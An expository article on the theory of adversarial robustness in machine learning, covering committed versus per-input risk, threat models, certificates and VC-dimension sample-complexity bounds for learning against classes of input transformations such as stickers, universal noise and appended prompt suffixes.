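# Worst-case input transformations in adversarial robustness theory

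## How an attack becomes a class of input transformations

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately tampers with its inputs. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) trace research on the problem back more than two decades. They date the surge of interest to work on image classifiers in 2013 and 2015, which called the altered images "adversarial examples". Since then researchers have found similar weaknesses in speech recognition, reinforcement learning and large language models.

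*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates poisoning, which corrupts a model during training, from evasion, also called test-time attack, which changes only the inputs to a trained model. Its examples of altered inputs include stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs and people in glasses whom a system misidentified in a high-security setting.

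A theorem about evasion has to represent the attacker mathematically. One way is to use a set of functions from inputs to inputs. The attacker may apply any function in the set, and the theorem concerns the most harmful one, however hard it would be for a real attacker to find.

### Three attacks written as maps

Take a photo as a list x of pixel values. A sticker has its own pixel values p and covers certain positions, which a mask m marks with 1, leaving 0 everywhere else. The altered photo is

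T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. A noise pattern v that the attacker adds to every photo is simpler still: T(x) = x + v. For a language model, x is a prompt, and an attacker who appends a string s applies the map T(x) = "x followed by s".

Each choice of sticker and position gives a different map, as does each v and each s. The transformation class 𝒯 is the set of all maps available to the attacker. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) list these attacks (patches, "universal" noise and attack prompts) as instances of their framework in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, a paper on test data that differ from the training data. In each attack, the attacker can prepare p, v or s in advance and then use it on unseen inputs.

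The more usual model of a test-time attacker uses a perturbation map U, which assigns to each input x a set U(x) of altered inputs, any of which the attacker may substitute for x. For images, a common choice is the set of all z whose every pixel lies within ρ of the corresponding pixel of x. A transformation class 𝒯 always yields a perturbation map, U(x) = {T(x) : T in 𝒯}, but this conversion loses information. For example, the class of all maps x ↦ x + v with no entry of v larger than ρ in absolute value yields the pixel-wise set above (apart from values outside the allowed pixel range). U alone does not determine whether the attacker must use one noise pattern for all photos or may design a new one for each.

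### Committed risk and robust risk

A predictor h assigns a label h(x) to every input x. An unknown data distribution D generates pairs (x, y), where y is the correct label of x. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a pair from D. This equals the average E[1{h(x) ≠ y}], where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

An attacker can enter this formula in two places. A committed attacker fixes one transformation before seeing the inputs it will meet. The damage is the error under the worst single transformation, which Montasser and colleagues write with the supremum (the maximum, or the least upper bound where no maximum exists) outside the average:

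committed risk of h = sup over T in 𝒯 of E[1{h(T(x)) ≠ y}].

A per-input attacker looks at each input and then picks the worst alteration of it. The supremum moves inside, and the average becomes the share of inputs that some allowed alteration can spoil:

robust risk of h = E[sup over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y}].

Montasser (2023) uses this second formula throughout *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* and points out that it reduces to the ordinary error when U(x) contains only x.

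If U comes from 𝒯 as above, committed risk never exceeds robust risk. For any T in 𝒯 and any pair (x, y), the point T(x) belongs to U(x), so 1{h(T(x)) ≠ y} is at most the supremum of 1{h(z) ≠ y} over z in U(x). Averaging over D preserves this inequality, and since it holds for every T, it also holds for the supremum over 𝒯.

The gap can be large. Suppose the data consist of three equally likely inputs, h labels all of them correctly, and the attacker has three transformations, each of which makes h mislabel a different input.

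| Input | Under T₁ | Under T₂ | Under T₃ | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| x₂ | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| x₃ | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Share wrong | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The committed attacker must pick one column of the table and achieves an error of 1/3, while the per-input attacker can pick a cell in each row and achieves an error of 1. With n inputs and n transformations of this kind, the errors are 1/n and 1. For a finite class 𝒯, robust risk is at most |𝒯| times the committed risk, and the table reaches this bound exactly. The bound holds because an input counts towards robust risk only if at least one transformation causes an error on it. Robust risk is therefore at most the sum of the errors under the separate transformations, each of which is at most the committed risk.

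An infinite class of transformations can have a milder effect. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the correct label is 1 at or above some threshold t and 0 below it, and the classifier h uses the same threshold. The attacker may add any number between −ρ and ρ. Adding ρ to every input makes h misclassify those within ρ below t, while subtracting ρ makes it misclassify those from t up to t + ρ. If 5% of inputs lie within ρ of the threshold on each side, committed risk is 5%, because a single shift applied to all inputs causes errors on only one side. Robust risk is 10%, because the attacker can choose a different shift for each input.

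The two agree if a single transformation harms almost every input as much as any other transformation could. This holds automatically when the class also contains every map made by applying different members to different inputs. If the attacker in the table could also choose the map that applies T₁ to x₁, T₂ to x₂ and T₃ to x₃, that map would produce an error rate of 1, so having to commit to one map would not weaken the attack. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves such an equality for two-class problems, where the attacker may use every measurable map (a mild condition that keeps the probabilities well defined) that moves no input further than a budget ε. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same exchange of maximum and average for an attacker who has no hard budget but incurs a penalty that grows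 with the distance moved.

Pydi and Jog's result requires that the attacker be allowed to use a separate map for each label. Suppose an ambiguous photo carries label 0 half the time and label 1 half the time, and the attacker can push it to either side of the predictor's boundary. In the formula for robust risk, the attacker chooses z after seeing y, so the attacker can always cause an error. A map that depends on x alone sends the photo to one point, where h gives one answer, and that answer is right half the time.

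A sticker attack puts the same sticker on every photo and can't tailor it to each one. So for stickers, shared noise and appended strings, it matters whether the attacker chooses the change before or after seeing the input. Even when the two orders give the same risk, the worst map depends on the predictor. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) includes a short lemma that rewrites robust risk as ordinary error on data transformed by a map T_h, where the subscript marks the map's dependence on the predictor h. A defender therefore can't just find the worst map once and retrain on its output, because the retrained predictor may have a different worst map.

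### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and when. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) organizes it around the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and gives two reasons for requiring one. First, an attacker without limits could rewrite the model's weights or replace the picture with a different one, and no defense against altered inputs would work. Second, a claim of robustness with no stated threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

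The two risk formulas already specify most of a threat model. The class 𝒯 or the map U sets what may change and by how much, and the position of the supremum sets when the attacker chooses the change. The attacker optimizes against a given h and so knows the predictor completely, even when it must commit to a transformation before seeing the inputs. Security researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable key. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to black-box attackers with the same powers over the input, but robustness to black-box attackers does not imply robustness to white-box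 ones.

The formulas don't account for the computation needed to find an attack. A supremum ranges over every transformation in the class, including ones that no existing computer could find. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes counting computational effort among an attacker's capabilities, which would bring the model closer to real attackers. Most of the theory doesn't count it, so its guarantees may be stronger than a defender needs and are correspondingly harder to get.

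### Label preservation

Both formulas compare the answer on the altered input with y, the correct label of the original, which makes sense only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Montasser and colleagues state this assumption, label preservation, at the outset for every T in 𝒯. A small sticker on a stop sign satisfies it, but a sentence appended to a prompt may violate it, since the sentence can change what the prompt asks for.

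A class of transformations can be too rich to allow useful guarantees. If the sticker covers the whole image, so that T(x) = p for every photo x, then every predictor h gives the same answer for every photo and, with two equally common labels, errs half the time. No predictor can then have a committed risk below 1/2. A theorem that promises a risk close to the best possible would still be true, but a predictor that ignores its input and always answers 0 already achieves 1/2. If the attacker may also choose which picture to paste over each photo, every predictor that ever uses both labels has a robust risk of 1.

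Pydi and Jog give a formula that shows how this happens gradually. For two equally common classes and a budget ε, the lowest achievable robust risk is ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when the inputs of one class are matched with those of the other. The threshold is 2ε because the attacker can move both members of any closer pair to their midpoint, where no predictor can tell them apart. If every input of one class is more than 2ε from every input of the other, D is 1 and a perfect predictor can exist. As ε grows, D falls to 0, and no predictor can do better than random guessing.

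A limit on pixel change cannot always separate harmless alterations of a real image from ones that change its class. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, alter a photo of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same largest pixel change, 240 on a scale of 255. The picture still shows a rose hip after random noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, but the fourth alteration turns it into a picture of a different class. Any limit that allows the blur must also allow the change of class, and a predictor that gives the same answer for every allowed image will call the new object a rose hip. A limit tight enough to exclude the change of class also excludes the harmless blur. Muthukumar and colleagues stress that robust accuracy, the complement of robust risk, measures how stable an answer is, and that a stable answer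 may not be correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that changes within a per-pixel limit can still alter which digit people see. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could move its answer off the correct digit. They then altered 100 test images within that limit, trying to change what people saw, and asked a group of people to label the results. Their automated method changed the human label in 37% of cases, and alterations made by hand did so in 88%. The classifier agreed with people on 60% and 12% of these images, respectively. The guarantee still held, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another, so the classifier kept giving the original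 digit when that was no longer correct.

No choice of distance solves the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always places inputs of the same class nearer than inputs of another class is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, researchers keep 𝒯 small enough that label preservation is plausible and accept that it misses some attacks. Montasser's thesis also covers the opposite extreme, where an attacker chooses test inputs without restriction. Guarantees are possible there, but only if the predictor receives its test inputs in batches and is allowed to decline to answer.

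### Attacks, certificates and learning bounds

The most common evidence of robustness is a measured attack, in which a researcher searches for harmful alterations to test inputs and reports how often the model still answers correctly. Each alteration found proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that an input is safe, because a better search might succeed. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Computing the exact worst case is usually intractable, and random tests are a poor substitute. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

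Defenses supported only by tests against particular attacks have a poor record. Hanneke and Shaeiri list several heuristic defenses that stronger attacks later broke, many of them with attacks adapted to the defense. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that a study testing one fixed perturbation against one fixed defense cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defense. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against ranking models by attack success rates from different studies unless the threat models and the attackers' objectives match.

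A certificate is a proof, for one input x, that no attack within the threat model changes the model's output. The certified radius is the largest amount of change the proof covers. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and that also have a certificate. In the digit experiment, it was 87% at a radius of 0.4. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since an input without a certificate may still be safe, while an attack gives an upper bound. If an attack on that same classifier had found errors on 10% of the test images, the classifier's robust accuracy on them would have been between 87% and 90%. Certificates for large networks are hard to obtain, and one of the main sources is randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over random noise added to the input.

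Committed risk never exceeds robust risk, so if a single fixed sticker fools a model on 30% of photos, both risks are at least 30%. If a search that designs a new sticker for each photo succeeds on 30%, robust risk is at least 30%, but committed risk could be far lower. A certificate that covers all of U(x) protects x from both committed and per-input attackers.

Certificates and attacks both concern a finished model. A learning bound is about the procedure that produces one. It compares the learner's output with the best predictor in some class H, for instance all neural networks of a given architecture. Given m training examples drawn independently from D, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ

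risk of the learned predictor ≤ lowest risk of any predictor in H + ε,

where "risk" can mean ordinary error, committed risk or robust risk. The name for this style of guarantee is PAC, for "probably approximately correct". In the realizable case some predictor in H has zero risk; the agnostic case makes no such assumption. Because the promise is relative, it can be weak in absolute terms. If every network of the chosen architecture has a robust risk of at least 40%, a perfect learning bound still allows 40% plus ε. It also does not identify which inputs are safe.

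### What a learner needs: VC dimension and sample complexity

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples that suffices for a given ε and δ. For the threshold predictors described earlier, H contains every rule of the form "answer 1 if x ≥ t, otherwise 0", and one of these rules is correct. A learner can place its threshold at the smallest training example with label 1, or always answer 0 if there is none. It then errs only on inputs between the true threshold and its own. These inputs make up more than a share ε of the data only if none of the m training examples fell in the first ε of probability above the true threshold, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 90 examples are enough, since 0.95^90 is just under 0.01.

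This calculation depends on how flexibly the rules in H can label a set of points, not on the number of rules, which is infinite. H shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible assignment of labels to them, some rule in H produces it. The VC dimension of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, since t can lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter a pair a < b, because no threshold gives a the label 1 and b the label 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that assign 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it can label two points in all four ways, but cannot give three points in a row the labels 1, 0, 1, so their VC dimension is 2.

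In ordinary learning, with no attacker, a class H is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. To learn such a class, it is enough to choose a predictor from H with the fewest errors on the training data.

Such a learner is proper, meaning that its output must be a member of H. An improper learner may output something else. For example, it might train three interval rules that answer 1 on [0, 5], [0, 1] and [4, 5] respectively, then take their majority vote. The vote answers 1 on [0, 1] and on [4, 5] but 0 in between, which no single interval can do. Without an attacker, learnability never requires this extra freedom. Against a per-input attacker, the natural proper learner is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), an idealized form of adversarial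 training. It picks from H a predictor with the fewest training examples that some allowed alteration can cause it to misclassify. RERM can fail even in the realizable case, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, fixes this by taking a majority vote over many RERM predictors, each trained on a different resample of the data.

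## Learning when the attacker's transformations are fixed in advance

Suppose a developer has m untampered labelled examples and knows the class 𝒯 from which a committed attacker will choose, such as all stickers of a certain size. Montasser and colleagues ask how large m must be for the developer to pick a predictor that does nearly as well as possible against the worst transformation in 𝒯. In their theory, a transformation can also represent a change that isn't an attack, such as a different hospital's scanner or a city new to a self-driving car.

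Write err(h, T) for the probability that h(T(x)) ≠ y when the pair (x, y) comes from D. The committed risk of h is the supremum of err(h, T) over 𝒯. Let OPT be the lowest committed risk that a predictor in H can achieve. The goal is a predictor ĥ that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, satisfies

err(ĥ, T) ≤ OPT + ε for every T in 𝒯.

As with any learning bound, this promise and those that follow are relative to the best predictor in H, and OPT may be large.

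The most direct learning rule tries every transformation on the training set. Let err_S(h, T) be the share of training examples for which h(T(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ. The learner chooses

ĥ = the h in H with the smallest value of max over T in 𝒯 of err_S(h, T).

RERM, by contrast, counts a training example as an error if any transformation causes it to be misclassified. In the earlier table of three inputs and three transformations, RERM would give h a score of 1, while the rule here gives it 1/3, the share of errors in the worst column.

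### From training error to committed risk

A predictor could do well under every transformation on the training examples and still do badly on new examples. The law of large numbers rules this out for one predictor and one transformation chosen beforehand. But the learner chooses ĥ after looking at the data, and the attacker may choose T after looking at ĥ, so the training error has to be a good estimate of the error on new examples for all pairs (h, T) at once.

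Montasser and colleagues get this from ordinary learning theory by regrouping the formula. Applying T to an input and then h to the result is the same as applying the single predictor h∘T to the original input. So err(h, T) is the ordinary error of h∘T on untampered data. Let H∘𝒯 be the class of all such compositions and vc(H∘𝒯) its VC dimension. The classical theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applied to this class, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h in H and all T in 𝒯 simultaneously,

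|err_S(h, T) − err(h, T)| ≤ c·√((vc(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/m),

where c is a universal constant. If m is a large enough multiple of (vc(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε², the right-hand side is at most ε/2.

Let h* be a predictor in H whose committed risk is OPT, or arbitrarily close to OPT if no predictor attains it.

1. For every T, err(ĥ, T) is at most err_S(ĥ, T) + ε/2, and therefore at most the worst training error of ĥ plus ε/2.
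2. The worst training error of ĥ is at most that of h*, because the learner chose ĥ to minimize this quantity and h* was available.
3. The worst training error of h* is at most its committed risk plus ε/2, which is OPT + ε/2.

Together these give err(ĥ, T) ≤ OPT + ε for every T, which is the paper's Theorem 2.1, with a sample size of O((vc(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε²). Because the bound holds for every T, it applies even if the attacker knows ĥ completely.

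### What proper learners cannot avoid

The learner above is proper, and its sample size depends on vc(H∘𝒯), which can be much larger than vc(H). Theorem 2.2 shows that proper learners can't always avoid this dependence. For every number k, Montasser and colleagues construct a class H with VC dimension 1 and a class 𝒯 for which vc(H∘𝒯) is at least k and every proper learner needs at least on the order of vc(H∘𝒯) examples.

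In an example with k = 100, there are 300 base points. Each set P of 100 base points has one transformation, T_P, and one predictor, h_P. T_P maps the 300 base points to 300 copies that no other transformation uses. h_P outputs 0 on T_P's copies of the points in P and 1 everywhere else. The data are uniform over 200 of the base points, and the correct label is always 1. If P consists of the 100 points that never occur, h_P makes no errors under any transformation, so OPT is 0.

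A proper learner has to output h_Q for some set Q of 100 points, and the attacker responds with T_Q, which causes an error on every point of Q that occurs in the data. After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 of the 200 points that occur. At least half of the points it hasn't seen also occur, but the examples don't show which. If the 200 occurring points were chosen at random, then on average at least 50 points of Q occur, whatever Q the learner picks, so the expected error is at least 50/200, or 25%.

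An improper learner can solve this example by returning the predictor that always answers 1, which is perfect but isn't in H. Montasser and colleagues left open whether improper learners can do better in general. Two later papers on per-input attackers, one by Montasser and one by Hanneke and Shaeiri, settle part of the question, although neither was written to answer it. Both give improper learners that need only on the order of (vc(H) + log(1/δ))/ε examples when some predictor in H has zero robust risk, however many alterations the attacker may choose from. If 𝒯 is countable, a predictor with zero committed risk also has zero robust risk, because a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero. Committed risk never exceeds robust risk, so the guarantee then also holds against the committed attacker.

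The argument fails when no predictor in H is perfect. Hanneke and Shaeiri give an optimal bound for that case, but it compares the learner with the lowest robust risk in H, which can be far above OPT. If H contained only the predictor from the earlier table, the lowest robust risk would be 1 and OPT would be 1/3.

### How large the composed class can get

Theorem 2.1 is useful only if vc(H∘𝒯) is under control. Montasser and colleagues bound it in four cases.

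| Transformations | Predictors | Bound on vc(H∘𝒯) |
|---|---|---|
| N maps of any kind | Any H | O(vc(H) + log N) |
| Linear maps, possibly infinitely many | A linear first layer with no restrictions, then any function from a fixed family | vc(H) |
| ReLU networks of depth L | ReLU networks of depth K | O((K + L)·P·log P), where P counts the parameters of both |
| Maps from d bits to d bits | Any H on d bits | O(log d)·(vc(H) + sum of the VC dimensions of the d output bits) |

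The finite case follows from counting. Let d = vc(H). By a standard lemma of Sauer, Shelah and Perles, H can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways when m is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. Each transformation moves the m points somewhere else, and H can label the moved points in at most that many ways too. With N transformations, H∘𝒯 produces at most N·(em/d)^d labellings. Shattering m points takes 2^m labellings, so it is impossible once

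m > log₂N + d·log₂(em/d).

The bound depends on N only through its logarithm. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text, to a prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁴, but log₂N is only about 312. If the predictor is a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless, and it comes from a class of VC dimension 1,000, the inequality above gives an upper bound of about 3,610 on vc(H∘𝒯). The same formula gives about 3,050 for a single transformation, so protecting against every 20-token suffix instead of one known suffix raises this bound by less than a fifth. Doubling the suffix length doubles log₂N, to about 625.

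These figures concern only the number of examples. The learning rule still takes a maximum over 10⁹⁴ suffixes for every candidate predictor, which no computer can do by enumeration. The bound also doesn't limit OPT, so more examples won't help if some suffix makes every filter in the class fail.

Any general bound on the number of examples proper learners need must grow at least as fast as log N, apart from constant factors. For example, the construction with 300 base points has about 2²⁷¹ transformations, so log₂N is about 271, and 100 examples are provably too few.

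When the attacker's map and the predictor are both ReLU networks, their composition is a deeper ReLU network, and Montasser and colleagues apply a known bound on the VC dimension of such networks. For example, if the predictor has 10 layers and a million parameters and the attacker's networks have 5 layers and 200,000 parameters, the bound for the composition is about 1.8 times the bound for the predictor alone.

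On strings of d bits, 𝒯 is always finite, but log N may be very large. If the attacker can compute each output bit by any weighted vote of the input bits, there are roughly 2^(d²) possible votes for each output bit, so log₂N is about d³. The VC dimension of a weighted vote is only d + 1, so the bound in the last row is of order log d·(vc(H) + d²). The maps must preserve the string's length, so this bound does not cover inputs longer than those in training.

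### Linear transformations and shared weights

In the linear case, the bound does not depend on 𝒯. Suppose every predictor in H multiplies the input by a matrix W and passes the result to a function f, and that W may be any matrix of a given size. If the attacker first applies a linear map T, the predictor computes f(WTx). WT is a matrix of the same size as W, so h∘T is already in H. Composing with 𝒯 therefore adds no new predictors, and the VC dimension can't grow. This covers rotating, shifting or masking an image, which are all linear operations on its pixel values.

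However, the lemma guarantees very little about the actual error. The map T(x) = 0, which turns every image black, is also linear. It makes the guarantee as useless as a sticker over the whole image does, but it doesn't change the number of examples in the theorem.

A sticker is not quite a linear map, because it turns a black image into one that shows the sticker, while a linear map must send zero to zero. It is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The usual remedy is to give every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which makes the map linear on the longer vector. For a neural network this amounts to a bias term b in the first layer that training can set freely. Universal noise v then has an especially simple effect: W(x + v) + b equals Wx + (Wv + b), so only the bias changes. (If software afterwards clips the pixels to their valid range, the map is no longer affine.)

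The lemma's proof doesn't cover convolutional networks, ResNets or transformers, although Montasser and colleagues write that the lemma applies to them. The proof needs a first layer that can be any matrix, and these networks share weights across positions. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere in the image. If a sticker masks some pixels, the combined matrix WT has zeros for those pixels and the old filter weights elsewhere, and no single filter applied everywhere produces that matrix. Transformers have the same problem because they use one embedding table for every position, and an attacker who overwrites particular positions creates a first layer that treats positions differently.

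With shared weights, both the proof and its conclusion can fail. One example is a minimal convolutional network that multiplies all d pixels by one shared weight w, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its VC dimension is 1. Suppose the attacker can blacken any set of pixels, which is a linear map. On the d images with exactly one lit pixel, the network with w = 1 outputs 0 if the attacker has blackened the lit pixel and 1 otherwise. Compositions of the network with the attacker's maps can therefore label these d images in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least d. For a grayscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the VC dimension rises from 1 to at least 50,176.

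One way to get a valid bound anyway is to replace H with a larger class whose first layer is unrestricted, apply the lemma there and accept the larger VC dimension. The increase can be large. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, applied at every second position of a 224 by 224 color image, has 9,408 weights. An unrestricted matrix between the same inputs and outputs has about 120 billion.

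The other way is to count transformations, which works for any architecture. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels in three colors with 256 levels each has 60,000 bits of content, and its position in the image adds about 15 more. The extra term is then of order 60,000, which is much larger than for the suffix but small compared with the number of parameters in a modern image classifier. The figure of 312 for suffixes also applies to transformers. In both approaches, the bound still depends on the VC dimension of the predictors. For transformers, that dimension is a separate research question, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) addresses it.

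### Training with an ordinary learner

A developer may not be able to search over H and 𝒯 jointly. Often they have only a standard training procedure, which takes a labelled dataset and returns a predictor with few errors on it. The ideal version is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a predictor from H with the fewest training errors. Montasser and colleagues show how to reach the same goal by calling ERM as a black box.

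If OPT is 0, data augmentation is enough. The developer adds every transformed copy of every training example to the dataset, with its original label, and runs ERM once. Some predictor in H is right on all the copies, so ERM finds such a predictor, and O((vc(H∘𝒯)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) original examples guarantee a committed risk of at most ε. The enlarged dataset can be impractically big. An alternative based on boosting replaces the single run with several runs on small samples, and the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the size of the enlarged dataset.

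If no predictor is perfect, augmentation can produce a predictor with high worst-case error, because ERM on the enlarged dataset minimizes the average error over transformations. Suppose there are 100 transformations. Predictor A makes no errors under 99 of them and is always wrong under the last, while predictor B errs on 5% of inputs under each. A's average error is 1% and B's is 5%, so ERM returns A. An attacker can then cause an error on every input by choosing the last transformation.

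The remedy is to weight the transformations and keep adjusting the weights. Montasser and colleagues set this up as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a predictor to make the error small and the other chooses a transformation to make it large. The second player uses multiplicative weights, a standard method for repeated games:

1. Give all N transformations equal weight.
2. Draw a training set by repeatedly picking a random example and a transformation with probability proportional to its weight, then run ERM on it to get a predictor h_r.
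3. Multiply the weight of each T by exp(η·err_S(h_r, T)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for R = 8·ln N/ε² rounds.

Transformations that still cause many errors gain weight, so they appear more often in the next training set. With R rounds, the step size η is equal to ε. For ε = 0.1, an error of 50% multiplies a transformation's weight by about 1.05 before rescaling. For a million transformations, R is about 11,000, and each round includes a full training run.

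The final predictor picks one of h₁, …, h_R at random for each input. By the multiplicative weights guarantee, the average error of the R predictors under the worst single transformation exceeds their average error under the changing weights by at most ε/4. In each round, ERM comes within ε/4 of the lowest error that any predictor in H can achieve under the current weights. That lowest error can't exceed the lowest worst-case training error in H, because a weighted average never exceeds a maximum. The remaining ε/2 covers the difference between error on the training data and error on new data, as in Theorem 2.1.

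The attacker may know the list of predictors but not the random draw. A developer who wants a deterministic predictor can take a majority vote, but the guarantee weakens to 2(OPT + ε). The vote is wrong only where at least half of the predictors are wrong, so its error is at most twice their average error.

For the 20-token suffixes, the number of rounds would be about 173,000 at the same ε, which is large but finite. Step 3 is the obstacle because it updates 10⁹⁴ weights in every round. The sample size and the number of rounds grow with log N, but the work per round grows with N.

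Montasser and colleagues also argue informally that 𝒯 generally has to be finite if only ERM is available. Their example has one data point, x = 5, with label 0, and an attacker who may add any positive whole number to x. ERM on any finite set of shifted copies may return a threshold just above the largest one. The attacker can then cause an error by shifting the point past that threshold.

### When the worst case is a poor target

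Montasser and colleagues give an example, with three predictors and three transformations, in which minimizing the worst error leads to a predictor that nobody would want.

| Predictor | Error under T₁ | Error under T₂ | Error under T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| h₂ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| h₃ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three have a committed risk of 49%, so the learning rule may return any of them, including h₃. A tie-breaking rule would solve the problem for this table, but not for a slightly different one. If the error of h₃ were 48% in every column, the learning rule would have to return h₃, even though this would raise the error by 47 percentage points under T₁ and T₂ and lower it by only one under T₃.

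Alternatively, the learner can choose the predictor with a training error of at most ε under as many transformations as possible. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with O((vc(H∘𝒯)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, if some predictor in H has an error of at most ε/3 under k transformations, the chosen predictor has an error of at most 3ε under at least k. In the table, with ε = 3%, h₁ has an error of at most 1% under two transformations, so the chosen predictor must have an error of at most 9% under at least two, and only h₁ does. The method also works if the developer weights the transformations by how likely they seem.

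This suits a developer who has listed many conditions that might occur and does not expect to handle all of them. It is weaker against an attacker, who can look for a transformation the learner does not handle. For example, h₁ is barely better than a coin toss under T₃.

The other alternative accounts for some transformations being harder than others. Let OPT_T be the lowest error that any predictor in H achieves under T alone. The regret of h under T is err(h, T) − OPT_T, and the learner minimizes the worst regret instead of the worst error. Agarwal and Zhang proposed this objective in 2022 for other kinds of distribution shift. Montasser and colleagues illustrate it with a second table.

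| Predictor | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| h₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both predictors have a committed risk of 1/2. But h₁ achieves the lowest possible error under every transformation, so its regret is 0, while h₂ has a regret of 1/2 under T₁. Minimizing regret also selects h₁ in the first table. The sample size is of the same order as in Theorem 2.1, and a version of the game also works here, after one extra ERM run per transformation to estimate OPT_T.

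Minimizing worst-case regret can increase the error that a real attacker is able to cause. Suppose H contains only two predictors, one with errors of 0% and 40% under two transformations and the other with errors of 15% and 30%. Their worst regrets are 10 and 15 points, so the learner picks the first predictor. A committed attacker can then cause 40% error instead of 30%. For a developer who expects a deliberate attacker, committed risk is still the right quantity to minimize, provided that 𝒯 contains no transformation under which every predictor fails.

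### The parity experiment

In the paper's one small experiment, Montasser and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units to compute parity, the product of 18 inputs that are each +1 or −1. They used 7,000 training examples out of the 262,144 possible input combinations. Reordering the inputs never changes the product, so they let 𝒯 be the set of all permutations. They trained one version of the network in the ordinary way, and in the other, whenever the network classified a training example correctly, they randomly permuted its inputs before updating the weights. They ran each version with five random seeds and plotted accuracy on 1,000 test inputs. A second task used 21 inputs and 5,000 examples. Its target was the majority vote over the parities of three groups of seven inputs, and 𝒯 included only those permutations that leave the answer unchanged.

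These tests measure whether known symmetries help a network learn from few examples, not whether it is robust to an attack. The test inputs were uniformly distributed, and permuting them leaves that distribution unchanged. As the authors note, any predictor's committed risk therefore equals its ordinary error, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing a transformation.

Knowing the permutations also makes most labels in the first task easy to infer from the training sample. Two inputs are permutations of each other exactly when they contain the same number of −1s, so the 262,144 inputs fall into only 19 groups, with one label per group. A sample of 7,000 will usually include all but the few smallest groups, which contain a negligible share of the inputs. Stickers and suffixes relate training examples much less closely. The training method was also a heuristic that used random permutations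 instead of the worst ones, so the experiment tested neither the learning rule nor the game.

### Other ways to describe what may change

Distributionally robust optimization also minimizes a worst-case error, but it usually takes the worst case over all distributions within some distance of D. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if the new distribution contains inputs that never occur under D. A sticker attack produces such inputs, since ordinary photos don't show the sticker, so no finite KL limit around D includes the attack, even though it is a single simple map. A KL limit does allow a rare type of photo to become twice as common, which no sticker can cause.

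*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) combines them by placing the KL limit on the choice of transformation. Its method learns a probability distribution over transformations, and its guarantees cover the average error under that distribution and any other within a KL limit of it. A committed attacker corresponds to a distribution that always selects one transformation T. If the learned distribution gives T probability q, the KL divergence between the two is ln(1/q). With a million equally likely transformations, this is about 13.8, so a guarantee with a smaller limit does not cover the attacker.

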